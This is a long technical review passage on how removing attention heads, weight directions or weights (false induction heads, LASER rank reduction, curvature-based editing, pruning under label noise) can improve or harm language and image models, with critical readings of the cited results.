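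They calculated the scores on a toy dataset of sports, animals and plants, and zeroed the five heads in GPT-J that scored highest. On the 14 other datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong labels and prompts with right ones, with only a small loss when the labels were right. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. The heads were chosen on a different dataset, so picking the best ones can't have inflated the result. As their name suggests, the five heads also favor the wrong label. On the toy dataset they raised its logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, whereas random sets of five heads averaged about zero. The benefit is less dependable when fewer of the prompt's labels are wrong. With half of them wrong, removal closed only 15% of the gap on average, and it widened the gap on some datasets.

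Halawi and colleagues argue that overthinking doesn't come from too little training, because it also occurs in Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B was trained according to newer scaling laws, which are formulas for dividing computing power between model size and training data. When the labels were wrong, the model did better on all 14 datasets if it was stopped after layer 19 than if it was run in full.

I would not put much weight on this argument as it stands.

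These scaling laws show how to allocate a fixed amount of computing power well, but they don't show when further training stops helping. The evidence from Llama-2-7B also comes from skipping whole layers, and GPT-NeoX overthinks even though removing its late heads doesn't help it.

A better reason to doubt that longer training would help is that it would reward copying the pattern of labels. Real documents tend to be consistent, so a list that has used odd labels so far will probably keep using them, and copying the pattern lowers the loss on such text. The test, however, counts the true label as correct even when the prompt makes the false one more likely to come next.

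### What removing these heads may cost

Users sometimes want a model to follow an odd pattern. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where each answer is one more than the true sum, so 7 fits the pattern. After 16 examples, Google's Gemma-2 9B gave the answer that fit the pattern 86% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six heads with the outputs those heads produce when the examples are ordinary sums, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

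This intervention raises accuracy from at most 14% to 100% for a user whose examples contained a mistake, but lowers it from 86% to 0% for a user who meant the extra one. Both users write the same prompt, so even a very flexible model couldn't satisfy both. This resembles the conflict between tasks A and B more closely than a clash between sums and recipes would.

The six heads have different effects. For example, one raises the score of the number that is one more than the ordinary sum, and another raises the scores of all larger digits. The heads also contribute to tasks with legitimate but unusual rules, such as shifting letters in a cipher or adding in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. Ye and colleagues tested 100 base-8 sums of each of three kinds.

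| Kind of sum | Example in base 8 | Correct with the six heads | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as in base 10 | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits differ from base 10 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 16 | 0 |
| Only the last digit differs | 25 + 16 = 43 | 14 | 0 |

Without the heads, the model always gives the base-10 answer. With them, it gets 30 of the 200 harder sums right but makes 7 mistakes on the easy ones, so the heads help slightly with base 8.

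Ye and colleagues infer that zeroing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. This is plausible but an extrapolation, because they intervened on heads in Gemma that apply a rule to numbers, not on the five heads in GPT-J that copy labels. However, the evidence that removing those five heads does little harm comes from classification with correct labels, where following the examples and knowing the answer lead to the same result. It wouldn't reveal a loss of the ability to follow unusual rules. Testing GPT-J on ciphers or invented labels with the five heads zeroed would show whether that ability is lost.

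### Stored knowledge against the text

A prompt can also contradict a fact that the model learned in training. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, told eight models, for example, that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked them for the capital of France. On average, the models answered from stored knowledge 49.7% of the time and from the prompt 50.3%.

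Some heads in the middle and later layers retrieve the stored fact, while others copy the answer from the text. Jin and colleagues identified them by replacing each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a prompt that lacked the key word, and measuring how the balance between the two answers shifted. They held all the other heads at their normal outputs so that self-repair by later heads couldn't distort the measurement. Zeroing the heads that worked against stored knowledge raised the share of answers that came from it to 93.7%, and zeroing those that worked against the text raised the text's share to 88.8%.

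The heads were selected using only questions about capitals, but the effect carried over to other subjects. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of questions about official languages that the model answered from stored knowledge rose from 19% to 74%, so the heads' role seems fairly general.

Neither removal makes a model better in general, because the text is sometimes wrong and the stored knowledge is sometimes out of date. Jin and colleagues tested whether removal could improve answers to real questions. They gave three models 1,000 questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of which was relevant. They zeroed the 3% of heads that worked most strongly against using the text. The scores measure how much of the right answer appears in the response.

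| Model | Intact | Heads removed | Instruction to rely on the text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-J | 54.8 | 58.6 | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 | 55.4 | 54.1 | 56.7 |

Zeroing heads raised scores by 4.8 points on average, twice the gain from telling the model to rely on the text. (The paper gives an average gain of 6.2 points for zeroing heads, but that figure matches the results for zeroing combined with the instruction.) Zeroing 5% of the heads helped less than zeroing 3%. Every question came with a relevant passage, so the test favoured models that rely on the text, and misleading passages might well have reversed the result. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explored how zeroing heads affects the models' other abilities.

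### Interference between languages

Multilingual models tend to get worse at each language when developers add too many languages. Researchers usually attribute this to limited capacity and add parameters. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) instead removed attention heads. They took XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, and fine-tuned it on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 15 languages, they then estimated every head's Shapley value from 512 sentence pairs and removed the four to nine heads whose values were very probably negative.

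On about 5,000 separate test pairs per language, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points, and by 3.8 points in Chinese. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili, where it made almost no difference.

One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative value for each of the other 14 languages. In one example, it linked the endings of two Swahili phrases that both mean "I live". Held and Yang suggest that it captures an occasional pattern in Swahili and adds noise in other languages. This resembles the conflict between tasks A and B, but the benefit to Swahili is hard to detect. Removing the four heads selected for English, including this one, lowered accuracy in Swahili only from 63.4% to 63.3%. Removing the other three may have offset a larger loss from removing this one.

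Accuracy in English also rose, from 84.1% to 85.1%, or about 50 more correct answers. This gain is harder to explain as a compromise between languages, because the last stage of training used only English. The harmful heads may be left over from the earlier multilingual stage, or the gain may occur because training optimizes loss rather than accuracy.

The largest gain came from a different task, labelling each word's part of speech. Removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to an average of 55.3%, so about 5 of the 12 points depended little on which heads were removed. In seven of the 13 languages tested on this task, no head met the threshold for removal.

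### Data that training never included

Fine-tuning XLM-R on English gave Chinese no weight in the final objective, which corresponds to a share of zero for task A in the two-task model. Training then sets the coefficient of $U$ to 2, which is ideal for task B but leaves task A with a risk of 4. Removing the head reduces that risk to zero. Removing a head can therefore improve performance on data absent from training even when training made no compromise between the tasks.

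Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024) found a small example in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*. They trained an attention model with eight heads on images of handwritten characters to decide which of two labelled images a third image matched. Using a theory of how the heads work together, they scored each head's contribution to this task and removed the two with the lowest scores, which held a quarter of the model's parameters. Accuracy fell slightly on unfamiliar characters but rose on pictures of clothing.

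Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the two heads may have been too specialised for handwritten characters. They didn't use the clothing pictures to score the heads, so the gain didn't come from picking heads that did badly on those pictures. But the result comes from one small model, and they didn't examine what the two heads computed.

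## Weight directions that store memorised or noisy content

Researchers can remove much finer parts of a network than whole heads, such as some of the patterns inside a single weight matrix. Removing such patterns from GPT-J nearly doubled the share of factual questions it answered correctly. The usual explanation is that the deleted patterns held noise, although their presence had lowered GPT-J's training loss, and a related deletion in another model badly damaged its arithmetic.

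### Splitting a matrix into directions

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here $v_i$ is an input pattern, $u_i$ is an output pattern, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link between them. Both patterns have length 1, and the input patterns are at right angles to each other, as are the output patterns. Each piece measures how much of $v_i$ the input contains, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. These pieces are the matrix's directions. For example,

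$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction that responds to the sum of the two inputs has strength 4, and the one that responds to their difference has strength 2. For the input (1, 0), the whole matrix gives (3, 1). Without the weaker direction, it gives (2, 2).

Keeping the $k$ strongest directions gives the closest approximation to $W$ that $k$ directions allow, but replacing $W$ with this approximation may change the network's behaviour a lot. For example, a direction of strength 0.1 contributes 5 units to the output when the input contains 50 units of its pattern, which is more than a direction of strength 2 contributes when its pattern is barely present.

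### A gain in accuracy and a loss in prediction

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth is in There*. LASER keeps a chosen fraction of the strongest directions in one weight matrix of one layer and deletes the rest, without retraining. They tried different matrices, layers and fractions, and picked the best combination.

The most closely studied model was GPT-J, tested on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Removing weight directions from a single layer raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1%. When the cut was chosen using 20% of the questions and tested on the other 80%, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0%, so picking the best cut can't explain the gain. Larger cuts kept adding right answers without losing earlier ones, whereas random changes would have done both. The large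 gains came from cutting later MLP layers. Cutting early MLP layers hurt performance, and cutting attention matrices helped little.

Sharma and colleagues also measured GPT-J's perplexity on its training data, a large collection of text called the Pile. Perplexity worsened from 4.8 to 5.0 when they cut MLP input matrices, which means loss rose by about 0.04, from 1.57 to 1.61.

These two results together show that the deleted directions hurt GPT-J on CounterFact but served the objective it was trained on. The gain is therefore another case of a mismatch between a test and the training objective. (Sharma and colleagues suggest that rescaling the logits might undo the rise in perplexity. If so, much of what the directions contributed on ordinary text would be a better level of confidence.)

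### Common words and wrong answers

Before the cut, GPT-J often gave a common word such as "the" or "of" in answer to questions it later got right. To find out what the deleted directions contained, Sharma and colleagues reversed LASER and kept only those directions. On the same questions, the model then gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. The researchers suggest that the matrix holds several conflicting answers, which combine to produce a common word.

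The recovered facts tended to be rare in the Pile. The model evidently already had some information about them, because removing the weight directions added none.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a more specific account. They argue that MLP layers learn which words commonly follow which, while attention layers learn to work out the answer from the rest of the text. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned these probabilities to the next word:

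| Next word | Intact model | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |

"The" is a valid next word here. The intact model continued the sentence with "the north of Spain", which is good English but would count as an error in a test that accepts only "Spain" as the next word. The cut lowers the loss by 1.33 when "Spain" comes next and raises it by 2.92 when "the" does. Considering only those two words, the cut lowers the average loss only if "Spain" follows at least 2.2 times as often as "the". The intact model predicted "the" six times as often as "Spain".

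Chen and colleagues also point out that a better prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", gets "Spain" from the unmodified model. This suggests that LASER can change what kind of answer the model gives without improving its knowledge.

### Why word associations settle in MLP layers

To see how this division arises, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 tokens, with one token serving as a trigger. Half the time, a target token followed the trigger. The target stayed the same within a sequence but varied between sequences. The rest of the time, a filler token followed, which was the same in every sequence. Each sequence ended with the trigger, and the model had to predict the next token. It had to look back through the sequence to find the target, but it could predict the filler just by recognising the trigger.

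The trained model gave the filler a probability of about 0.5, which matches how often the filler appears in the training data. Without its second MLP layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. Removing the layer therefore lowers the loss from about 0.69 to 0.02 on a test where the target is always right. On data like the training data, it would raise the loss from 0.69 to about 2, because the model gives the filler very little probability.

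The model learned to predict the filler within the first few training steps and the target only later. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model whose trainable weights start at zero. In this model, the filler follows the trigger a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and there are $N$ other tokens. After one step of gradient descent, the MLP layer raises the filler's logit above the others by about $\eta_f\alpha$, and the attention layer raises it by about $\eta_v\alpha/N$, where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the step sizes. The MLP layer receives the trigger as its input every time, so the examples reinforce each other. The attention layer starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal. A larger $\eta_v$ can compensate, but the attention layer then needs many more examples to learn the association reliably.

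Once the MLP layer predicts the filler, the attention layer can specialise in predicting the target. Chen and colleagues prove that in the simplified model, with unlimited data, the next training step directs attention towards places where the target follows the trigger and away from places where the filler follows it.

They also studied a model with no MLP layer, in which one matrix has to store both associations. For a version with two possible targets and a filler share between 0.2 and 0.4, they prove that the weaker of the matrix's two directions ends up holding the filler. With that direction deleted, the probability of the target approaches 1 as training continues. LASER works as intended here, but it raises the training loss. The filler still appears in 20% to 40% of cases, and the cut model gives it a probability that shrinks towards zero, so the loss on those cases grows without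 limit.

Real models learn in a similar order. Pythia-1B began predicting "the" in sentences like the one about Mary and John after about 10 training steps, but learned to prefer the right name only after about 2,000. Applying LASER to the model at 14,000 steps raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

The evidence for better reasoning on harder problems is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with one to eight worked examples in the prompt.

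| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, intact | 56.0% | 72.2% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3, cut | 66.1% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 44.7% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cut | 46.1% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, intact | 72.6% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cut | 73.6% | 75.6% | 77.7% | 77.0% |

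LASER helped all three models when the prompt contained one or two examples and hurt them when it contained four or eight. Only Phi-3's gain with one example was large, and adding a second example helped Phi-3 more than LASER did. If LASER had removed something that generally interferes with reasoning, it should have helped with eight examples too. It may instead partly make up for a prompt that doesn't show clearly enough what kind of answer to give.

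### Later work on rank reduction

Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, come to a similar view of LASER. They made the search faster by calculating how the loss on a task changes with each singular value:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} v_i.$$

At a stationary point this slope is zero for the training loss, but it can still be positive or negative for the loss on a particular task. (They recommend deleting directions with negative slopes. As the formula is written, a negative slope means that strengthening the direction would lower the loss, so the stated rule seems to have the sign reversed.)

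Sreeram and colleagues found that 100 examples were often enough to choose a good cut, and concluded that the cut mainly adapts the model to the format of the questions. One exception was FEVER, a fact-checking test, where LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy from 50.2% to 56.2% with the full selection set, but only to 50.4% when they chose the cut with 100 examples.

Some gains may not even involve a better grasp of the format. On Epistemic Reasoning, a test with two possible answers, Sreeram and colleagues raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37.1% to 62.9%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model always gave one answer before the cut and always gave the other after it. RoBERTa, a very different model, also started at 37.1%, which makes this explanation more plausible. Counting how often the models gave each answer would show whether it is correct.

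This matters for the claim that LASER works on newer and larger models. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar, 2026) reports gains in seven more models with up to 57 billion parameters, but its main comparison of them uses only Epistemic Reasoning. After the cut, all seven scored between 58.3% and 63.5%. If 62.9% of the questions have the same answer, a model could score about as well by always giving that answer.

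Accuracy can also rise while the loss gets worse. Across three models and eight datasets, Sharma and colleagues found that LASER raised accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations, but in six of those the loss on the test answers rose too. When GPT-J identified a person's gender from a short biography, its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% and its loss from 3.86 to 4.20. A loss of 4.20 corresponds to a probability of about 0.015 for the right answer. The accuracy score compares only the two permitted answers, so it can improve even when the model assigns both a very low probability.

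### Ranking directions by curvature

LASER ranks directions by their strength in the matrix. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead rank them by how sharply the loss curves when the weights move along them. They wanted to stop models from reciting training text.

They ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. For each MLP matrix, they recorded the input vector $a$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. (To estimate the curvature correctly, they calculated $g$ as if the next token were one drawn from the model's own predictions.) They then averaged over all positions to get two matrices:

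$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

The eigenvectors of $A$ are input patterns $v_j$, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared component of the input along $v_j$. The eigenvectors of $G$ are output patterns $u_i$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to a change in the output along $u_i$.

Adding a small amount $\epsilon$ of the direction $u_i v_j^\top$ to the matrix changes the loss on one prediction by about $\epsilon\,(v_j \cdot a)(u_i \cdot g)$. The average square of the slope $(v_j \cdot a)(u_i \cdot g)$ estimates the curvature, and it equals $\lambda_i\mu_j$ if the two factors vary independently. A direction therefore has high curvature if its input pattern is common and the loss is sensitive to its output pattern.

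Merullo and colleagues then rewrote the matrix in terms of these directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

They kept enough of the highest-curvature directions to account for 60% of the total curvature, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest. They edited two of the three matrices in each of three late MLP layers this way.

This ranking doesn't select the directions whose deletion would raise the loss least. By the formula in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleting a direction should raise the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$, but the ranking leaves out $C_{ij}$. It can therefore delete a direction that has low curvature but in which the matrix has a large component.

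### Why memorised text looks flat on average

The loss on a single memorised passage is usually sharply curved, because a small change to certain weights can make the model lose the exact wording. But those weights matter little for other passages. Suppose each of 1,000 passages depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Each direction's average curvature is 0.1. A direction that helps a little with every passage, and has a curvature of 1 for each, averages 1 and ranks well above them.

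The activations in OLMo-2 fit this account. At the input to one late MLP layer, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the input patterns 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

Deleting the flat directions nearly stopped the model from reciting passages, but it also had other effects.

| Measurement | Intact | After deletion |
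|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Memorised historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on separate ordinary text | 19.04 | 22.84 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions answered from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
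| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |

The rise in perplexity corresponds to a 0.18 increase in loss, so the deleted directions helped predict ordinary text as well as memorised passages. Deleting directions by singular value gave similar results on recitation and perplexity, so these two measurements don't show a clear advantage for ranking by curvature.

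Logical reasoning mostly survived the deletion, but it's doubtful that it improved. The largest gain among the 27 tasks was 12 of 250 questions, on true-or-false expressions. If the deletion had no real effect but flipped 10% to 20% of the answers at random, the expected largest gain would be about 10 to 15 questions. Only five tasks improved, and 18 got worse.

### Images with false labels

The clearest gain came from an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Before training, they gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the classifier could predict only by memorising them.

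They then deleted flat directions from the first and last MLP layers. The model gave the memorised false label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Deleting directions by singular value raised it only to 67.8%.

This gain is different from GPT-J's because the new images are of the same kind as the training images. The deleted directions helped with the training labels, including the false ones, but made the model worse at classifying images it hadn't seen. (Other kinds of pruning can also help after training on false labels, as the next section explains.)

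A similar effect is known in statistics. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) draws on work showing that fitting pure noise can make predictions depend more on chance features of the training sample, and that removing uninformative directions afterwards can reduce the error. The paper also cautions that such editing is too coarse to remove specific pieces of information.

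### Is it noise?

"Noise" is a poor description of what LASER removed from GPT-J, unlike random labels, which contain no information about new images. The removed components favoured common words. Predicting these words lowers the loss because they often do come next, so the predictions look like noise only on a test that requires other answers.

After some of its weight directions were deleted, OLMo-2 worked out every intermediate number in one word problem correctly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations: the model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either way, the deleted directions were helping it get the right answer.

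Average curvature can't distinguish weight directions used for rare skills from those that store memorised text. If a direction is essential for arithmetic but arithmetic makes up 1% of the text, its average curvature is a hundredth of its curvature on arithmetic. Both kinds of direction can look flat because each matters for only a small share of the text.

The deletion also damaged OLMo-2's recall of rare facts. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the intact model, while its knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. LASER, by contrast, helped GPT-J most with rare facts. The two methods rank directions differently, and the researchers chose LASER's cuts to recover answers but OLMo-2's to suppress recitation. Both methods deleted directions from late MLP layers, so it can't be generally true that such directions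 hold noise.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found in *Small Singular Values Matter* that weak directions can be important. They divided the directions in Pythia's matrices into ten groups by strength and deleted one group at a time. In the MLP matrices, deleting the weakest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a group from the middle.

Staats and colleagues try to reconcile this with LASER by arguing that weak directions become important mainly during fine-tuning. Deleting the weakest tenth from BERT hardly changed accuracy when they fine-tuned the model afterwards, but reduced it sharply when they had fine-tuned the model first. However, fine-tuning after the deletion could have repaired the damage, so the comparison doesn't show that the directions were unimportant beforehand. Their result in Pythia, which they hadn't fine-tuned, suggests that weak directions can matter even without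 fine-tuning.

A direction's singular value is also a poor guide to its importance in the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits. According to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), removing the directions with the smallest singular values can raise the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than removing directions at random.

The pattern in Llama-3.1-8B was almost the reverse of GPT-J's. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that cutting weak directions from selected MLP layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.14 but lowered scores on five reasoning tasks by an average of 15.3 points. The same kind of cut in a matched random selection of matrices lowered the scores by only 2.0 points. A small change in perplexity therefore doesn't show that the deleted directions were dispensable.

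A better test of whether a direction holds noise would be to delete it and measure the loss separately on training passages, new text of the same kind, and rare skills such as arithmetic. If the direction stores only accidental details of the training data, deleting it should raise the loss on the training passages but leave the other two losses unchanged or lower.

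## Gains that longer training would also have brought

Removing a component may help only because training stopped too soon, in which case more training would have brought the same improvement with the component still in place. Training can be unfinished in three ways. The loss may still be falling when training stops. A component may be stuck at a setting where its gradient is almost zero, so further training hardly changes it. Or the training loss may have levelled off while weight decay is still removing an earlier solution to the task.

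Longer training should help if the loss is still falling or if weight decay is still changing the weights, although weight decay can take a very long time to have a visible effect. Longer training should do little for a component that is stuck.

### Pruning with nothing removed

Image classifiers often improve after pruning. Researchers have usually explained this by saying that a smaller network has less room to memorise its training data. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation with a simple control in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*.

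Researchers started from a trained network, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, restored the larger step size from early in training, and trained the network again. After 21 rounds of this, less than 1% of the weights were left, and the network had trained for about 20 times as long as usual. The control went through the same rounds of retraining with no weights removed. The table gives error rates on test images.

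| Network and images | Trained once | Pruned and retrained | Retrained, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs in 10 classes | 6.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-20, photographs in 10 classes | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| ResNet-32, photographs in 100 classes | 30.3% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Extra training explains practically the whole gain. For VGG-16, the control matched the pruned network at every size down to about 1% of the original weights. The best pruned networks also had a lower loss on the training images than the originals, so the originals had not finished training. Size alone did nothing for VGG-16: narrower versions trained for the usual time had an error of 6.7%. (LeNet is a partial exception. A variant of pruning that also returned the surviving weights to their early values got its error down to 1.5%, which the control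 didn't match.)

These results come from pruning with retraining, not ablation, so they don't show how the networks performed right after the weights were removed. Earlier work that Jin, Carbin and colleagues cite found that networks that lost more accuracy right after removal tended to do better in the end. An improvement after pruning and retraining is therefore no evidence that the removed weights were harmful.

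Nobody retrained SmolLM3 after removing the heads, so extra training can't explain the rise in its arithmetic score. Training the intact model for longer on its usual mix of text would still be a useful control. If that brought the same 13 points, the heads would look undertrained; otherwise, a conflict between tasks would become more likely. In the small attention model of Nguyen and colleagues, removing a head helps one task even at the global optimum, where more training changes nothing.

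### Training on false labels

Extra training stops being a good explanation when some of the training labels are wrong. Jin, Carbin and colleagues gave random false labels to 15%, 30% or 60% of the training images and repeated the comparison. These are VGG-16's error rates on test images:

| False labels in training | Trained once | Pruned and retrained | Retrained, nothing removed | Narrower network, trained once |
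|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 15.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 59.5% | 26.8% |

The reported benefit of pruning was 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points. (The errors above imply about 37 points at the highest noise level, but another of the paper's tables lists a higher error for the pruned network, which fits 34.6 better.) Retraining without pruning brought only 1.5 to 3.3 points. Using a narrower network brought most of the benefit, so network size does matter here.

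The full-size network had learned the false labels. When 15% of the training labels were false, its average loss was 0.06 on the mislabelled images and 0.03 on the others, compared with 3.28 and 0.31 for the pruned network. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so the pruned network on average assigned the false labels a lower probability than chance. Its average loss over all the training images was about 0.76, more than 20 times that of the full network, but it misclassified fewer new images.

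Longer training can't bring most of this gain, because the full network already had a very low training loss, achieved partly by memorising false labels. The classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained on false labels improved for the same reason when they deleted flat weight directions. Jin, Carbin and colleagues confirmed that pruning helps by keeping the network from learning false labels. They trained full-size networks only on the images whose given label the pruned network had predicted. With 15% false labels, the error fell to 8.8%, lower than with pruning.

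### Setting weights to zero as a form of training

Removing a weight sets it to zero, and training may have been moving it there anyway. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, investigated this with small image classifiers. They trained a network, selected the weights that had ended up closest to zero, and reset the other weights to their starting values. Then they retrained the network with the selected weights frozen.

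Freezing the selected weights at zero generally worked much better than freezing them at their starting values. Zhou and colleagues also tried freezing at zero only the selected weights that had moved towards zero in the first round of training, and froze the others at their starting values. Those networks did as well as the ones with every selected weight at zero, and better when a large share of the weights was frozen. So the benefit seems to come from weights that training was already shrinking, rather than from zero being a good value for any unimportant weight. If a weight starts at 0.05 and training takes it to 0.01, setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction.

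The same idea also improved networks with no training at all. A network with random weights recognises about 10% of handwritten digits, which is chance. Zeroing the weights that would end up small after training, and leaving the others at their random values, raised this to nearly 40%. Also zeroing the weights that would change sign during training raised it to 80%. The choice of weights carries a lot of information from the training run, so these gains still depend on training. The results do show that removal can bring large gains when a network is far from trained.

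Findings about single weights may not apply to attention heads, because a head has thousands of weights and there is no reason to expect them all to be moving towards zero together. The equivalent measurement for a whole head is the slope of the training loss at $\alpha = 1$, which is positive if training was still scaling the head down.

### Heads fixed on the first token

More training helps only if the gradient is large enough to change the component. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token can have trouble here. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a share $p$. A small increase in the first token's attention score raises $p$ at the rate

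$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, and 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. The gradient for the weights that control the head's attention contains this factor. A head with very lopsided attention may therefore stay as it is even if a better pattern exists.

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, argues that something like this happened in BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 139 of the 384 heads gave more than half of their attention to the first token of the text, which Schallon calls collapse. Schallon repaired 108 of these heads by giving them new random weights for choosing and reading tokens, setting their output weights to zero, and training only those heads. Schallon then treated 39 more in a second round. Afterwards 379 heads counted as healthy, and perplexity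 on the training text had fallen from 16.99 to 15.10.

Schallon ran a control that trained the collapsed heads from their existing weights instead of new random ones, and none had recovered after 15 passes through the text. But the paper gives no perplexity for this control, so we can't tell whether extra training on the same text would have improved perplexity as much without the new weights. Perplexity could have improved even while the heads stayed collapsed. A head that looks only at the first token adds nearly the same vector everywhere, and even a constant vector can make a model favour tokens that are common in the new text. The training text contained a lot of web markup, and the repaired model began to insert markup into unrelated answers.

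Most of the improvement looks like adaptation to the training text. Perplexity rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 separate prompts and from 32.42 to 74.11 on ordinary web pages. When Schallon repeated the first round of repairs with web pages as the training text, perplexity fell to 29.30 on other web pages but rose to 29.59 on the 12 prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to lower perplexity on text like the training text and raise it on other text.

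In another experiment, Schallon added 18 heads, 14 of them healthy, to the original 108. Perplexity fell to 12.70 after 42 training steps and then rose again. Schallon concludes that even healthy heads had settled into a poor local minimum, but this was a single run. Schallon also attributes the later rise to overfitting, which is puzzling because overfitting should lower perplexity on the training text.

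At the start of that run, the 126 heads had output weights of zero and contributed nothing, so the model was in effect the original with those heads ablated. Its perplexity was 19.25, compared with 16.99 for the intact model, a loss increase of about 0.12. Removing the heads made the model worse, and the later improvement came entirely from retraining.

I also doubt that most of the collapsed heads were stuck. Their share of attention on the first token was typically above 0.8, but only three heads exceeded 0.95. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.95, so the gradient would be weaker than at its peak but far from zero. (Schallon attributes the collapse to a penalty that BLOOM applies to distant tokens and says it is steepest for the affected heads, but the paper's formula gives those heads the weakest penalties.) A fair test would train the same heads on the same text for the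 same number of steps, once from new random weights and once from the existing ones, and compare the loss on new text.

### A solution that outlives its use

The clearest case of harmful content that training later removes comes from a toy problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 when they reach 113 (so 100 + 20 = 7). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

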